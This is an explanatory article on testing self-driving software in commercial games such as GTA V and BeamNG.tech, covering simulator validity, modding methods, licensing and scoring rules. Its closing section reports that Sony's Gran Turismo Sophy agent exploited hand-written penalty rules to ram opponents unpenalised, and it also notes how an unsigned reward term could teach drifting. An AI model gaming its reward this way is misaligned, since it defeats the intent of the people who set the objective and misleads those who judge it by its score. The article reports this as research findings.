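# Commercial video games as test environments for self-driving cars, and how far their results hold on real roads

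## What it means to test a driving policy in a video game

A driving policy is the software that turns what a car senses into steering, throttle and braking. To test one in a video game, researchers connect it to the game in place of a human player and record whether the car stays on the road and avoids hitting anything. They have used games made for entertainment, such as Grand Theft Auto V and BeamNG.drive, because these already contain most of what a driving test needs, including roads, scenery and a car that responds to the controls. Game tests are also cheap, and nobody gets hurt in them. It is harder to determine whether a score from a game is a good guide to how the same software would drive a real car.

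### What a driving policy does

A driving policy is whatever turns observations into actions. As a car enters a left-hand bend at 50 km/h, the policy receives an observation many times a second (camera images, the car's speed, perhaps a satellite position) and has to return an action each time. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced a driving simulator of that name, writes the observation at time step *t* as *o*ₜ and the action as *a*ₜ, a set of three numbers for steering, throttle and brake. Researchers call the car under the policy's control the ego vehicle, to distinguish it from the surrounding traffic.

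In a modular policy, engineers split the job into stages. In the modular driver that Dosovitskiy and colleagues built, a neural network labelled every pixel of the camera image as road, sidewalk, lane marking, moving object or other static object. A rule-based planner then placed a series of points for the car to aim at, and a controller calculated the steering, throttle and braking needed to reach them. In the bend, the network would pick out the curving lane markings, the planner would place its points along the curve, and the controller would turn the wheel. If the car runs wide, engineers can look for the stage that went wrong. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) lists this ease of debugging among the design's advantages, along with the ability to replace one component without changing the others.

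An end-to-end policy learns as a whole to turn observations into actions. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained two, one of which imitated about 14 hours of human driving. The other used reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Its reward rose with speed and progress towards its goal, and fell for collisions and for straying onto the sidewalk or into the opposite lane. The term "end-to-end" is now used more loosely. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that many current end-to-end systems still contain recognisable stages for detecting objects or predicting traffic. These systems count as end-to-end because their developers train those stages to improve the final driving plan.

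Unrealistic game graphics can affect how a policy drives if it works from camera images, since it depends entirely on those graphics, but they don't affect a planner that gets lane positions directly from the game.

### Why road testing cannot settle the matter

The obvious way to find out whether a policy is safe is to put it in a car and count the crashes. The trouble is that fatal crashes are rare. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, worked out how much driving the count would take. If *R* is the chance of getting through any one mile without a failure, the chance of getting through *n* miles is *R*ⁿ. A fleet that covers *n* miles without failing therefore lets its developer claim a reliability of at least *R* with confidence *C* = 1 − *R*ⁿ, which rearranges to

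*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*).

American traffic produced 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher than that, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring a fatality rate of that size to within 20% would require enough driving to record about 96 deaths. That comes to 8.8 billion miles, or some 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are roughly 70 times as common as deaths, so the same test for injuries would require only a few million miles without one.

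Driverless fleets are much larger than they were in 2016. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. There is now plenty of road evidence about injuries, but Waymo still considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison of deaths and does not publish a separate figure for them.

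Those miles also accumulated after release and over many versions of the software. A developer who has just changed the code needs to know how the new version performs, and cannot wait for another 271 million miles. Road tests also expose other road users to the failures that testers are looking for, as Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) mention in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies. Simulation avoids this risk and lets testers repeat the same dangerous moment as often as necessary.

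### The games, and the simulators next to them

Most of the work discussed here uses four commercial games. Grand Theft Auto V (2013) is an action game in which players can drive freely around a fictional version of Los Angeles, with traffic, pedestrians and changing weather. In World Rally Championship 6 (2016), cars race one at a time against the clock on narrow asphalt, gravel and snow roads. Gran Turismo, a PlayStation series that began in 1997, simulates circuit racing. BeamNG.drive is best known for its physics. It models each vehicle as a network of weighted points joined by flexible beams, so bodywork bends and parts break under load. Its developer also makes BeamNG.tech, an edition for research and industry.

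Two other programs are included for comparison. TORCS, The Open Racing Car Simulator, is an open-source racing game from 1997 for which programmers write robot drivers. It has no pedestrians, junctions or cross traffic. CARLA, released in 2017, is a free, purpose-built simulator of town driving. It runs on Unreal Engine 4, an engine made for games, so it differs from a commercial game less in its graphics than in how much control it gives the tester.

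Dosovitskiy and colleagues' main complaint about Grand Theft Auto V was that it gave testers too little of that control. Researchers had already collected images from the game for vision systems. But the group argued that it fell short for scoring driving policies because testers could change little in the environment, had few ways to script situations or choose sensors, and got no detailed feedback when the car broke a traffic rule. The group was presenting a competing platform, but the limits it listed follow from the game being closed-source and made for a different purpose.

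### Three uses of a game

The complaint rests on a distinction that is easy to lose. Researchers use games in three ways.

- As a source of labelled images. Researchers can recover from the game which object produced each pixel, which saves people from outlining cars and lane markings by hand. Nobody needs to drive anything.
- As a place to train a policy. The software takes the bend thousands of times and adjusts itself.
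- As a place to score a policy. The finished software takes the bend, and the tester records how it did.

A game can be used to supply training images, to train a driving policy, or to compare finished policies, and success at one of these uses is not evidence of success at the others. Game images might help a network find lane markings in real photographs even if the game simulates tyre grip badly. Similarly, a policy trained in a game might take real bends well, but the same game might still rank two finished policies in the wrong order.

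Errors caused by the game are also easier to correct in training than in testing. Developers can follow game training with real data, or apply domain adaptation, a family of methods that help a model trained on one kind of image, such as game images, work on another, such as photographs. A wrong test score stays uncorrected unless someone drives the real car.

A policy trained and scored in the same simulator may learn behavior that works only in that simulator. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven driving models on turns in three simulators that rebuild real streets from recorded drives. Five of the models had a home simulator, on which their developers had trained them or reported results. On average, those five passed 64% of the turns at home and 36% on the other two simulators. These simulators are not games, but there is no obvious reason a game would avoid the same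 effect.

### Open loop, closed loop and the verdict

A tester can examine a policy on the bend in two ways. In an open-loop test, the tester gives the policy each frame from a recording of a human driving the bend and compares its output with what the human did. A closed-loop test instead lets the policy's outputs move the car, which changes what the policy senses next.

A small steering error has much larger effects in a closed-loop test than in an open-loop test. Suppose the policy steers slightly too little halfway round a bend. In the open-loop test, this counts as a small error on one frame, and the next frame still comes from the human driver's car, in the middle of the lane. In the closed-loop test, the car is now pointing slightly off course. At 50 km/h, an uncorrected heading error of two degrees moves it almost a metre sideways in two seconds. The camera then shows a view that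 the human driver never had and that the policy may not have seen in training.

Gao and colleagues compared open-loop and closed-loop results for 90-degree turns at junctions. In open loop, where each plan was judged separately on recorded drives, four leading models planned the turn successfully in 86–95% of cases. In closed loop, and under a more lenient rule, the same four passed between 9% and 68% of turns, depending on the model and the simulator. The researchers then took turns that a model normally passed and rotated the car by four degrees at the entrance to the junction. Between a fifth and a third of the turns failed when the rotation was towards the model's weaker side, and none failed when it was towards the other side. Shifting the car sideways by five centimetres had almost no effect. Codevilla, López and colleagues had already found, in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based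 Driving Models* (2018), that two models with identical open-loop error can differ dramatically in how they drive. A game can supply recorded frames for an open-loop test, but the better reason to test a policy in a game is that the policy can be run in closed loop.

A closed-loop run ends in a test verdict, a pass or fail based on a rule that someone has to write. For the bend, the natural rule is that the car must stay in its lane. An out-of-bounds failure is a run that fails because too much of the car left its lane, and the out-of-bounds tolerance is the share of the car that may be outside the lane before the run fails. If a third of the car crosses the line, the same run passes at a tolerance of 50% and fails at 10%.

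In tests with other traffic, testers often measure time to collision, the number of seconds until two road users would hit each other if both kept their present motion. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds. A scoring rule's omissions matter as much as what it measures. In the original CARLA experiments, a run succeeded if the car reached its destination in time, even if it ignored speed limits and red lights.

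### Where a game and a road can part ways

The reality gap is the difference between what happens in simulation and in the corresponding real situation. Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a test into six components. Each can be real or simulated, and each can change what happens in the bend.

| Part of the test | How the bend can differ |
| --- | --- |
| Road and weather | The game has clean lane markings and an even surface. The real road has worn paint and a wet patch. |
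| Other road users | Oncoming cars in the game follow a script. A real driver cuts the corner. |
| Sensors | The game draws a sharp image. A real camera has low sun and dirt on the lens. |
| Position | The game can supply exact coordinates. A real car has to estimate its own. |
| The car's physics | Tyre grip, weight and steering response decide how wide the car runs for a given turn of the wheel. |
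| Timing and onboard computer | The game may pause while the policy computes. At 50 km/h a real car travels 1.4 metres during a delay of a tenth of a second. |

Some differences between a game and a real road don't affect the test result. If a policy needs only the lane edges, the result can be right even when the game looks nothing like a real road. But the result can be wrong in a photorealistic game if its tyres grip better than real ones.

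A simulator test can give a wrong result in two ways. False confidence means that a policy passes in the simulator but fails in reality. For example, the car holds a bend on the game's dry asphalt but slides off the real one. A false alarm is a failure in the simulator that would not happen on the road. False confidence is the more dangerous error, but false alarms waste the time of engineers, who look for faults in the policy when the fault is in the simulator.

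*Cam2Sim* (2026) reports what looks like a clear false alarm, in which a driving system failed all three runs in an ordinary simulator but completed all three in the real world. When the researchers replaced the simulator's standard graphics with Gaussian splatting, a technique that rebuilds a scene from photographs, the system completed all three simulated runs. Three runs are very few, but the contrast suggests that the standard graphics caused the failures.

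### Predictive validity

One misleading bend does not make a game useless, and one accurate bend does not make it trustworthy. What a tester needs to know is the game's predictive validity: how well verdicts or rankings in simulation predict those obtained with a physical vehicle. To measure it, researchers have to run several policies in both places and compare. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019), a study of robots, proposed the ordinary linear correlation between the two sets of scores. If policy *i* scores *g*ᵢ in the simulator and *v*ᵢ in reality, and *ḡ* and *v̄* are the averages, the coefficient is

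Σ(*g*ᵢ − *ḡ*)(*v*ᵢ − *v̄*) / √[Σ(*g*ᵢ − *ḡ*)² · Σ(*v*ᵢ − *v̄*)²].

A correlation near +1 between simulated and real performance means that policies that do better in simulation also do better in reality. If the correlation is near zero, improvement in the simulator does not predict improvement on real roads, so developers cannot use the simulator to choose between policies.

Even when game and road results are highly correlated, the game can mislead a team about whether a policy is fit for the road. Suppose three policies each take the bend 20 times. They get round it 4, 8 and 12 times in the game, and 12, 16 and 20 times on the road. The correlation is a perfect 1, so a team could rely on the game to pick the best of the three. But that policy fails 8 times out of 20 in the game and never on the road, so a team using the game to judge its fitness for the road would wrongly reject it.

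Studies that compare simulated results with the driving of real cars tend to involve few policies. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) compared six versions of a driving policy in real vehicles and in a learned simulator, which generates its scenes with a neural network. The rankings matched, with correlations of −0.88 for hazardous lane changes and −0.84 for late braking (the minus sign presumably means that higher simulated scores went with fewer real incidents). With only six versions, unrelated scores would produce a correlation stronger than 0.81, in either direction, about one time in twenty. The result is therefore encouraging but only just statistically significant by the usual standard, and it covers two kinds of driving error that the developers chose as examples.

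## How researchers turn a commercial game into a test environment

A driving policy can operate with only a screen and a controller, as a player does, but testing the policy requires more. To compare two policies over fifty runs of the same bend, a tester has to know the true positions of the car and the lane, return the car to the start after each run, and control the oncoming traffic. The runs should also be similar enough for the comparison to be fair. Rockstar Games, which makes Grand Theft Auto V, offers no official way to do any of this, so researchers have borrowed techniques from players who modify games for fun.

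### Getting information out and commands in

Images are the easiest part to obtain. Each finished picture sits briefly in the frame buffer, a block of graphics memory, and the software people use to stream their games can copy it from there. Steering is nearly as easy, because Windows treats an emulated controller, which is a program, as a real gamepad. A policy can set the stick positions, and the game responds as it would to a player. VICE reported that the programmer Leon Hillman got openpilot, Comma.ai's driver-assistance software for real Hondas and Toyotas, to control cars in GTA V.

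Some tests need more than the colour picture, such as a depth image, which records the distance to the object shown at each pixel. The graphics card calculates these distances to decide which objects hide others, but doesn't display them. Programmers get them by intercepting graphics calls, the commands a game sends to a graphics library such as Microsoft's DirectX to draw each frame. A program placed between the game and the library can copy what passes. Researchers from Darmstadt University of Technology and Intel Labs intercepted these calls in the method they developed for extracting visual data from GTA V, which TechCentral described.

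The car's true state, including its position and speed, is harder to get because it is stored somewhere in the computer's memory. In memory inspection, a programmer searches for values that change as the car moves, then has a separate program read their addresses many times a second. A tidier method is to use a script mod, a type of player-written modification that runs inside the game and calls the same functions as the game's own missions. It can read the car's speed, place another car in the oncoming lane, change the weather or return the ego vehicle to the start of the bend. Both techniques are tied to one version of the game because an update can move the addresses and functions they rely on.

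Repeatable test runs are the hardest thing to get from a closed-source game. In GTA V, the traffic around the player varies from one visit to the next, and the game clock keeps running while the driving policy computes. A mod can clear the road and add chosen cars, but Rockstar's code then drives them, and testers cannot inspect that code.

### DeepDrive, the original version

Craig Quiter, an engineer who later worked on self-driving trucks at Otto, started DeepDrive in 2015 to package these techniques for other people. According to Sabin, in *Now Anybody Can Use 'GTA V' to Develop a Self-Driving Car*, companies including Intel had already modified the game for driving research but had not released their modifications. (A Princeton team built an environment of its own around the same game.)

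The first version of DeepDrive ran on a single Windows PC. The user loaded a saved game that put the car in a known place, moved the camera to the bonnet and started the program. According to the installation guide for DeepDrive, the loop then worked like this:

1. OBS, a free program for streaming games, copied each frame from the frame buffer.
2. The graphics card shrank the frame to 227 by 227 pixels.
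3. A neural network turned the small image into control values.
4. A control program sent those values to vJoy, a virtual joystick with one axis for steering and another for the throttle.
5. A gamepad emulator passed the joystick's movements to the game as if they came from an Xbox controller.

The DeepDrive guide describes the setup as "hacky" but working, and warns that things may not work on the first run. Users had to turn off the setting that pauses the game when its window loses focus. They also had to do without depth images because a recent game update had broken the hook that collected them. According to the guide, the fix should be simple. The game's standalone edition had an option to block updates, which would have prevented this kind of breakage, but the developers had tested DeepDrive only with the edition sold through the online shop Steam.

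The guide also includes an unplanned comparison of two computers. The car stayed in its lane about 90% of the time on a local computer and about 50% of the time on one rented from Amazon, with the same installation steps, though both figures are rough impressions. Delay may explain the difference. The frames that reached the network on the rented machine were somehow linked to the remote-desktop connection through which the user watched the game, so a slow connection left the network steering from outdated frames. The rented machine's older graphics card may also have been the cause, and nobody tested the two explanations separately.

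Still, a gap of that size matters to anyone who wants to use a game to evaluate driving software. The road and the software were nominally the same in both cases, and the difference came from the equipment. A tester who had only the rented machine could easily have concluded that the network was bad at keeping its lane.

### The link to Universe

OpenAI released Universe in December 2016 as a general way to connect AI agents to existing software. It put each program behind a remote desktop, and the agent received the screen image and sent back keyboard and mouse input, as a person would. The program itself needed no changes, according to bit-tech's *OpenAI launches Universe training platform*. Quiter had begun working with OpenAI in July 2016, and a version of DeepDrive built on Universe came out in January 2017.

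The new version cut setup time from about a day to about twenty minutes, according to the release text that DV Hardware published. Developers also no longer had to run everything on Windows. Quiter told The Register, in *Build your very own self-driving AI*, that Universe suited the project because the game could stay on Windows while the AI ran elsewhere, for example on Linux, "where most AI work is done".

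Even with Universe, DeepDrive still relied on modding frameworks and memory inspection to access GTA V's internals and turn the game into a simulator, according to DV Hardware. It also still worked best with the simulated joystick, although Universe agents more commonly used a keyboard and mouse. One would expect this in bends, where a joystick can hold the wheel at a slight angle but a key is either down or up.

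The release included a ready-made driving agent that had learned by imitation from 21 hours of driving. It could keep to its lane, react to traffic and cope with various kinds of weather, but these abilities were described without success rates, which makes the descriptions much less useful to a tester. Quiter told Sabin at the time that better benchmark measures were still being developed, so that researchers could compete over whose AI drove best. In early 2017, DeepDrive was a convenient place to train and watch a driving policy, but it did not yet have a settled way to score one.

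### DeepDrive leaves GTA V

By 2019 the project, by then spelled Deepdrive rather than DeepDrive, had moved to its own simulator, built on Unreal Engine. The developers do not explain the change in their documentation, but they list the data the new simulator reports at each step, much of which is hard to get from a closed game.

The readings include the distance from the centre of the lane, progress along the route, the positions of other vehicles, and which part of the car was hit in the last collision. In a sample printout, the car is 1,039 centimetres from the centre of its lane and has hit something other than a vehicle. In GTA V, a person could have seen on the screen that this run was bad, but a program would have needed extra tools to measure how bad. The new simulator also came with automatic grading through a service named Botleague.

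It also had a synchronous mode, in which the simulator waits for the policy's output before it advances. This avoids the kind of problem DeepDrive had on the rented machine, because a slow computer makes the test take longer without making the car drive worse. But a synchronous test also hides any failure that a real car's computing delay would cause, unless the tester adds that delay to the simulation.

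### How well CARLA's objection holds up

DeepDrive and other mods partly fix the problems with GTA V that Dosovitskiy and colleagues complained about later in 2017, some more fully than others.

The objection looks too strong as it applies to control over the scene. The maker of Charles, an AI driver for GTA V, told GTA BOOM that mods could set the time of day, the weather, the traffic, vehicle speeds and what happens after a crash. DeepDrive's developers had removed the violence from the game, and Quiter said that users could import a Tesla Model S or a custom-designed town. CARLA's advantage here was mainly convenience, since its users could change the weather or the number of pedestrians with one documented command and did not have to worry that the next update would break it.

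With a script mod, a tester can stage a situation in GTA V, such as placing an oncoming car at the entrance to a bend and sending it towards the car being tested. But the tester can't look up how the game's traffic decides when to brake, or replace that code. If the oncoming car behaves differently in two runs, there may be no way to find out why. CARLA's source code is open, and the rules for its traffic are published. At first, these covered lane following, traffic lights, speed limits and decisions at junctions.

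The complaint about sensors was largely right in 2017. DeepDrive's network had only the camera view shown on the screen, and the hook for depth images had already failed once. CARLA let users choose the number of cameras and set the position, angle and field of view of each, though at first it offered only ordinary colour cameras and computed images of depth and object type.

The objection is strongest on feedback to the tester, for example when the car cuts the inside of the bend. A researcher who builds driving simulators explained in a 2021 post, vhcd's *Just a video game?*, that the border of a lane in a game engine is only a polygon on the screen, with nothing to identify it as a lane border. To calculate how far the car is from it, software needs a separate description of where the lanes run, for which simulator builders often use a standard format, OpenDRIVE. Unreal also lacks this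 description, but developers can add it while they build the road. In GTA V, somebody has to reconstruct it from outside the game. CARLA reported from the start what percentage of the car's footprint was on the sidewalk or in a lane for oncoming traffic, along with the speed limit, the state of the traffic lights and the accumulated force of collisions, all of which a tester can use directly to judge the car's driving.

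The strongest argument for using a commercial game is its size. According to The Register, San Andreas, the state where GTA V takes place, is almost a fifth as large as Los Angeles and has 257 kinds of vehicle and 14 weather patterns. The CARLA simulator began with two small towns that had 2.9 and 1.4 kilometres of drivable road, and its developers employed a team of artists to build them. German Ros, one of CARLA's researchers, told Autonomous Vehicle International that turning a game engine into a proper simulator takes a large investment of staff and money. Rockstar had already paid to build a whole city. That makes GTA V very well suited to collecting varied images, but a short road with known lane edges is more useful for comparing two driving policies on a bend than a city without them.

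### BeamNG.tech, where the developer supplies the interface

Researchers who use BeamNG.tech avoid much of this trouble because the company that makes the game also makes the research tools. BeamNG publishes BeamNGpy, a library that lets a Python program control the simulator. The program can create a scene, place vehicles in it, attach cameras and other sensors to them, and send steering, throttle and brake commands. It can also read the road's geometry and each vehicle's position, speed and damage.

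In the bend example, a tester can therefore compare the car's position with the lane edges without searching the game's memory or guessing from the picture. Resetting the car takes one command. The program can also pause the simulation and advance it by a chosen number of steps, so the policy always has time to compute its next action. Because the interface is an official product, BeamNG has a reason to keep it working as the game changes.

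An official interface makes it far easier to know what happened in the simulator, which a tester has to establish before asking whether it would happen on a road. Researchers still can't inspect all the code that computes the physics, and being able to step through a simulation does not guarantee that repeated runs will give the same result. They also can't tell from the interface whether the simulated tyres grip like real ones.

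The other big difference is that a laboratory can get explicit permission for what it plans to do, because BeamNG offers the research edition free to academics and sells commercial licences to companies.

### Working without the publisher's permission

People who test driving software in GTA V through mods have no general permission of that kind. Quiter's code connecting the game to Universe carried the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse it, but the licence did not cover the game.

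Rockstar's terms of service limit players to "personal, non-commercial enjoyment". They also forbid players to modify the game without written permission or to reverse engineer it, except where the law allows that. These restrictions appear in both versions of the terms compared in Diffchecker's *Comparison-RockstarLegalTerms-Jan-24-2024_vs_Feb-28-2025*. A car company's test programme is plainly not personal enjoyment, and a university's probably isn't either.

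Both versions also prohibit using the game to develop or train generative AI tools, which the terms define as software that uses AI to create content such as text, images, audio or code. Take-Two, Rockstar's parent company, has the same clause in its terms for another game. The definition probably doesn't cover a policy that outputs only steering and throttle, but it almost certainly covers a neural network that generates driving scenes, of the kind some developers now use as a simulator.

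In practice, Rockstar tolerates much that its terms forbid. Its support page, *PC Single-Player Mods*, says that Take-Two will generally not take legal action against single-player, non-commercial mods for its PC games that respect other companies' intellectual property. The page also says that "this is not a license" and that Take-Two may withdraw the statement at any time. It excludes projects that import other companies' property or make new maps. Two features that Quiter mentioned in 2017, the imported Tesla and the custom-designed town, would seem to be excluded today.

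That policy came out of a dispute over OpenIV, a widely used modding tool. In June 2017, Take-Two's lawyers sent its developers a cease-and-desist letter, and the developers shut it down. Rockstar told PC Gamer that the target was malicious mods that disrupted online play, not single-player mods (*GTA modding tool OpenIV shuts down due to cease and desist*). After talks between Rockstar and Take-Two, the companies announced the more tolerant policy, and an updated OpenIV returned (GamesIndustry.biz, *GTA single-player mods are "generally" safe from legal action*).

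In August 2023, Take-Two had the AI mod Sentient Streets removed from Nexus Mods, along with a YouTube video of it, according to the mod's creator, who goes by Bloc. GamesIndustry.biz's *Take-Two shuts down AI GTA 5 mod* describes a story mod with more than 30 AI-generated voices that let players talk with the game's characters. Bloc told YouTube viewers that Take-Two had made no contact beforehand and had given YouTube the video's use of GTA V as its reason. The mod was free and open source, as Game Developer pointed out, but that did not protect it. The case is weak evidence about driving research, since artificial voices raise issues that a lane-keeping test does not, but it does show how quickly a project that depends on GTA V can lose its distribution.

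Rockstar's attitude to self-driving research is less clear. Companies such as the car maker Nio were using GTA V in 2017, apparently without involving Rockstar. Rockstar responded that it was open to automotive uses of the game, though the headline of NESN's *Rockstar Mad That ‘Grand Theft Auto’ Being Used By Driverless Car Developers* (2017) suggests that it was unhappy about how it learned of them.

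Game updates are a more routine risk than legal action. In May 2015, Rockstar acknowledged that recent updates to GTA V had made some single-player mods unplayable. In a statement reported by SiliconANGLE (2015), it said this was unintentional but also described mods as "by definition unauthorized". A published benchmark is useful only if other people can run it later and get comparable results. With GTA V, they may need an old version of the game, which its publisher has no obligation to keep available.

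### Whether researchers can use GTA VI

Grand Theft Auto VI came out on 19 November 2026, only for PlayStation 5 and Xbox Series X|S. Rockstar had not confirmed a PC version by the following day, according to IBTimes UK's *Is GTA 6 Coming to PC?* (2026). In October, VGC's *The PC version of Grand Theft Auto 6 is reportedly coming* (2026) had reported that a PC version would be released before the end of March 2027.

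For now, that rules out most of the techniques described above. DeepDrive's virtual joystick, frame-buffer hook and memory inspection all required a Windows PC on which researchers could run their own programs alongside the game. On a console, researchers could in principle record the video output and send commands through a controller adaptor. This would let a policy drive while a person watched the video and counted the crashes. But researchers couldn't use a script mod to keep the traffic the same between runs or return the car to the start of the bend, and they couldn't read the car's position directly.

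A PC version of GTA VI would let researchers use the familiar methods again, once modders had written new tools for it. Rockstar tolerates single-player mods for its PC games in general, so it would presumably tolerate them for GTA VI too, though Take-Two would keep the right to end this at any time.

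## How crashes and lane deviations are defined and scored

A tester who can read the car's position and detect collisions still has to decide what counts as bad driving. The tester must choose how much of the car may cross the lane line and whether scraping a barrier is as bad as hitting a pedestrian. Researchers have chosen very different rules, so the same drive can pass under one and fail under another.

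### One reward formula for TORCS and GTA V

The reward that guides a policy in reinforcement learning often doubles as a score, because researchers plot its total to show how well the policy drives. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations*, used one formula in both TORCS and GTA V. Their policy chose an action five times a second in TORCS and six times a second in GTA V. At each of these steps, an undamaged car earned

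(cos θ − sin θ − *lane_ratio*) × *speed*

and a damaged car earned −10. The symbols have these meanings:

- θ is the angle between the direction in which the car points and the direction of the road.
- *lane_ratio* is the car's distance from the centre of the lane, divided by the width of the lane.
- *speed* is how fast the car is moving. The paper gives no unit.

Suppose the car is in the bend at a speed of 20, pointing 5° away from the direction of the road and 0.7 metres from the centre of a 3.5-metre lane. The lane ratio is 0.7 / 3.5 = 0.2, the cosine of the angle is 0.996 and the sine is 0.087. The score for this step is (0.996 − 0.087 − 0.2) × 20, or about 14.2. A car at the same speed in the centre of the lane, pointing along the road, would score 20.

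When the brackets are multiplied out, *speed* × cos θ is the car's speed along the lane, *speed* × sin θ is its speed across the lane, and the last term is a deduction for being off centre. Gao, Xu and colleagues describe the aim as maximising the first speed and minimising the second.

This works only if the sine term is never negative. If angles to the left counted as negative, a car pointing 5° to the left would earn 1.08 times its speed, more than a car going straight. The best heading would be 45° to the left, earning 1.41 times the speed, so a policy trained this way would learn to drift to one side. The sine term must therefore be the absolute value, |sin θ|, although the paper prints it without the bars.

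The deduction for lane position is mild. A car whose centre is on the lane line earns half its speed, so driving there at 40 earns the same reward as driving in the middle of the lane at 20. A car heading straight but a full lane width off centre has a lane ratio of 1 and scores zero. On a two-lane road, that car could be in the middle of the oncoming lane and earn the same as a car parked safely in its own. The reward turns negative only if the car is further out or is also pointing the wrong way.

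How large the crash penalty is relative to the reward depends heavily on the missing speed unit. At 72 km/h, the step in the example is worth 14.2 points if the formula takes metres per second and 51 if it takes kilometres per hour. At 20 km/h, it is worth 3.9 or 14.2 points, respectively. The crash penalty is larger than the reward for one good step in only one of these four cases, when the car travels at 20 km/h and the formula takes metres per second.

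It is also unclear how long a car stays "damaged". If a dent counts until the game resets the car, one scrape subtracts 10 points at every later step, and the total penalty for a crash is very large. But Gao, Xu and colleagues also describe the reward as penalising the policy when it hits something, which suggests that the penalty applies only at the moment of impact.

On that second reading, a faster car can outscore a slower one even if it crashes. Over 100 steps, with the angle and offset from the example, a car that drives at 20 and never hits anything scores 1,418 points. A car that drives at 25 and takes damage in 12 of the steps scores 1,440 if the impacts don't slow it down. In practice a crash usually slows the car, and this is the main deterrent. Ten seconds at a standstill in TORCS is 50 steps, which loses about 700 points, while a policy that clips a wing mirror and carries on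 loses far fewer.

Gao, Xu and colleagues also tried a reward equal to the square of the speed, with no term for lanes or damage. The policy had to learn on its own that leaving the road or hitting an obstacle would slow it down. This reward is reasonable for testing whether a policy can learn from poor feedback, but it would be useless for judging a finished policy.

### How far out of the lane is too far

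Tests in BeamNG.tech often use a simpler pass-or-fail rule that ignores speed. *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest between programs that design virtual roads to make a driving policy leave its lane. A run fails when the share of the car outside the lane exceeds a set out-of-bounds tolerance.

It helps to turn the tolerance into a distance. Take a car 2 metres wide, driving parallel to a lane 4 metres wide. In the middle of the lane it has 1 metre to spare on each side. If its centre is *d* metres from the centre of the lane, and *d* is more than 1, then *d* − 1 metres of its width are over the line. The share outside is (*d* − 1) / 2, and the run fails when this exceeds the tolerance, which happens at

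*d* = 1 m + 2 m × tolerance.

Suppose the car runs wide in the bend until its centre is 2.4 metres from the centre of the lane, then returns. At its farthest point, 70% of the car is outside the lane.

| Tolerance | Offset at which a run fails | Verdict on the car that reaches 2.4 m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.2 m | Fail |
| 0.5 | 2.0 m | Fail |
| 0.85 | 2.7 m | Pass |
| 0.95 | 2.9 m | Pass |

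The driving is identical in all four rows, so a policy could go from failing this bend to passing it only because a tester edited one number in a settings file.

If the neighbouring lane is also 4 metres wide and a 2-metre-wide car is coming the other way down its middle, the near side of that car is 3 metres from the centre of the first lane. The ego vehicle reaches that point when its own centre is 2 metres off, so the highest defensible tolerance is 0.5. With any higher tolerance, a run can pass even though the car would have hit oncoming traffic. The same tolerance applies on the other side of the road, where there may be only grass.

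Biagiola and colleagues used very different speed and tolerance settings for the two drivers they tested. BeamNG.AI, the driver that comes with the simulator and knows the shape of the whole road in advance, drove at up to 70 km/h with a tolerance of 0.85. DAVE-2, a neural network that steers from camera images, drove at up to 25 km/h with a tolerance of 0.1. In the example lane, BeamNG.AI could stray 2.7 metres before failing and DAVE-2 only 1.2. They explain that the slower driver needed a lower tolerance for the roads to produce failures. Every road-building program faced the same two settings, so the comparison between programs was fair, but the failure counts don't show which driver keeps its lane better.

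The pass-or-fail rule also does not record how long the car was out of its lane. In their 2017 experiments with CARLA, Dosovitskiy and colleagues recorded an infraction when more than 30% of the car was over a lane for oncoming traffic or over the sidewalk, which in the example lane means an offset of 1.6 metres. They counted another infraction every two seconds, so a car that spent ten seconds on the sidewalk had five infractions. This method is still crude, but it gives brief and long departures different scores.

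### Gran Turismo Sophy and the problem of blame

A car can stay in its lane and still be in a crash that another driver caused. Sony AI faced this problem with Gran Turismo Sophy, a racing agent it trained by reinforcement learning in Gran Turismo Sport on the PlayStation 4. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) report in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* that the agent became faster than 95% of the human players in their comparison within a day or two of training. In October 2021, a team of Sophy cars beat four of the world's best Gran Turismo drivers.

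Racing drivers also have to behave acceptably around each other. The game flagged any contact between the agent's car and another, but gave no information about who was to blame. In races between people, judges called stewards decide who was at fault. They accept some accidental contact and consider the context, such as how the contact affected the other car's race. Wurman and colleagues found these judgements hard to express as a formula.

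Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes an early reward that included a penalty for every collision, whoever caused it. With this reward, the agent sometimes drove too timidly, braking near opponents or giving way when they approached. To see the effect more clearly, the team trained an agent with very large collision penalties. It pulled over to the side of the track, waited until the other cars had passed, and then drove round alone, which presumably kept its collision count low.

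The team next tried to penalise only the collisions that the agent had caused. It considered training a classifier to assign blame but had too few labelled collisions, so it wrote rules by hand after talking to stewards. Under every version of the rules, the agent found ways to hit opponents without incurring a penalty. Just over a week before its first public event, in July 2021, the agent was tested against skilled players from the game's developer, and it shoved opponents out of the way and blocked them aggressively. The players said officials would disqualify it from a real event.

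The final reward added up three penalties:

- a small one for any contact with another car, regardless of fault
- one for running into the back of another car, proportional to the square of the difference in speed
- on one of the tracks, one for collisions that the agent had probably caused, such as sideswiping a car on a straight or hitting one in the middle of a turn.

The penalty for any contact closed the loopholes, and because it was small, the agent no longer kept away from other cars. At the July event, the Sophy cars received two collision infractions and one warning, and the human drivers received one infraction.

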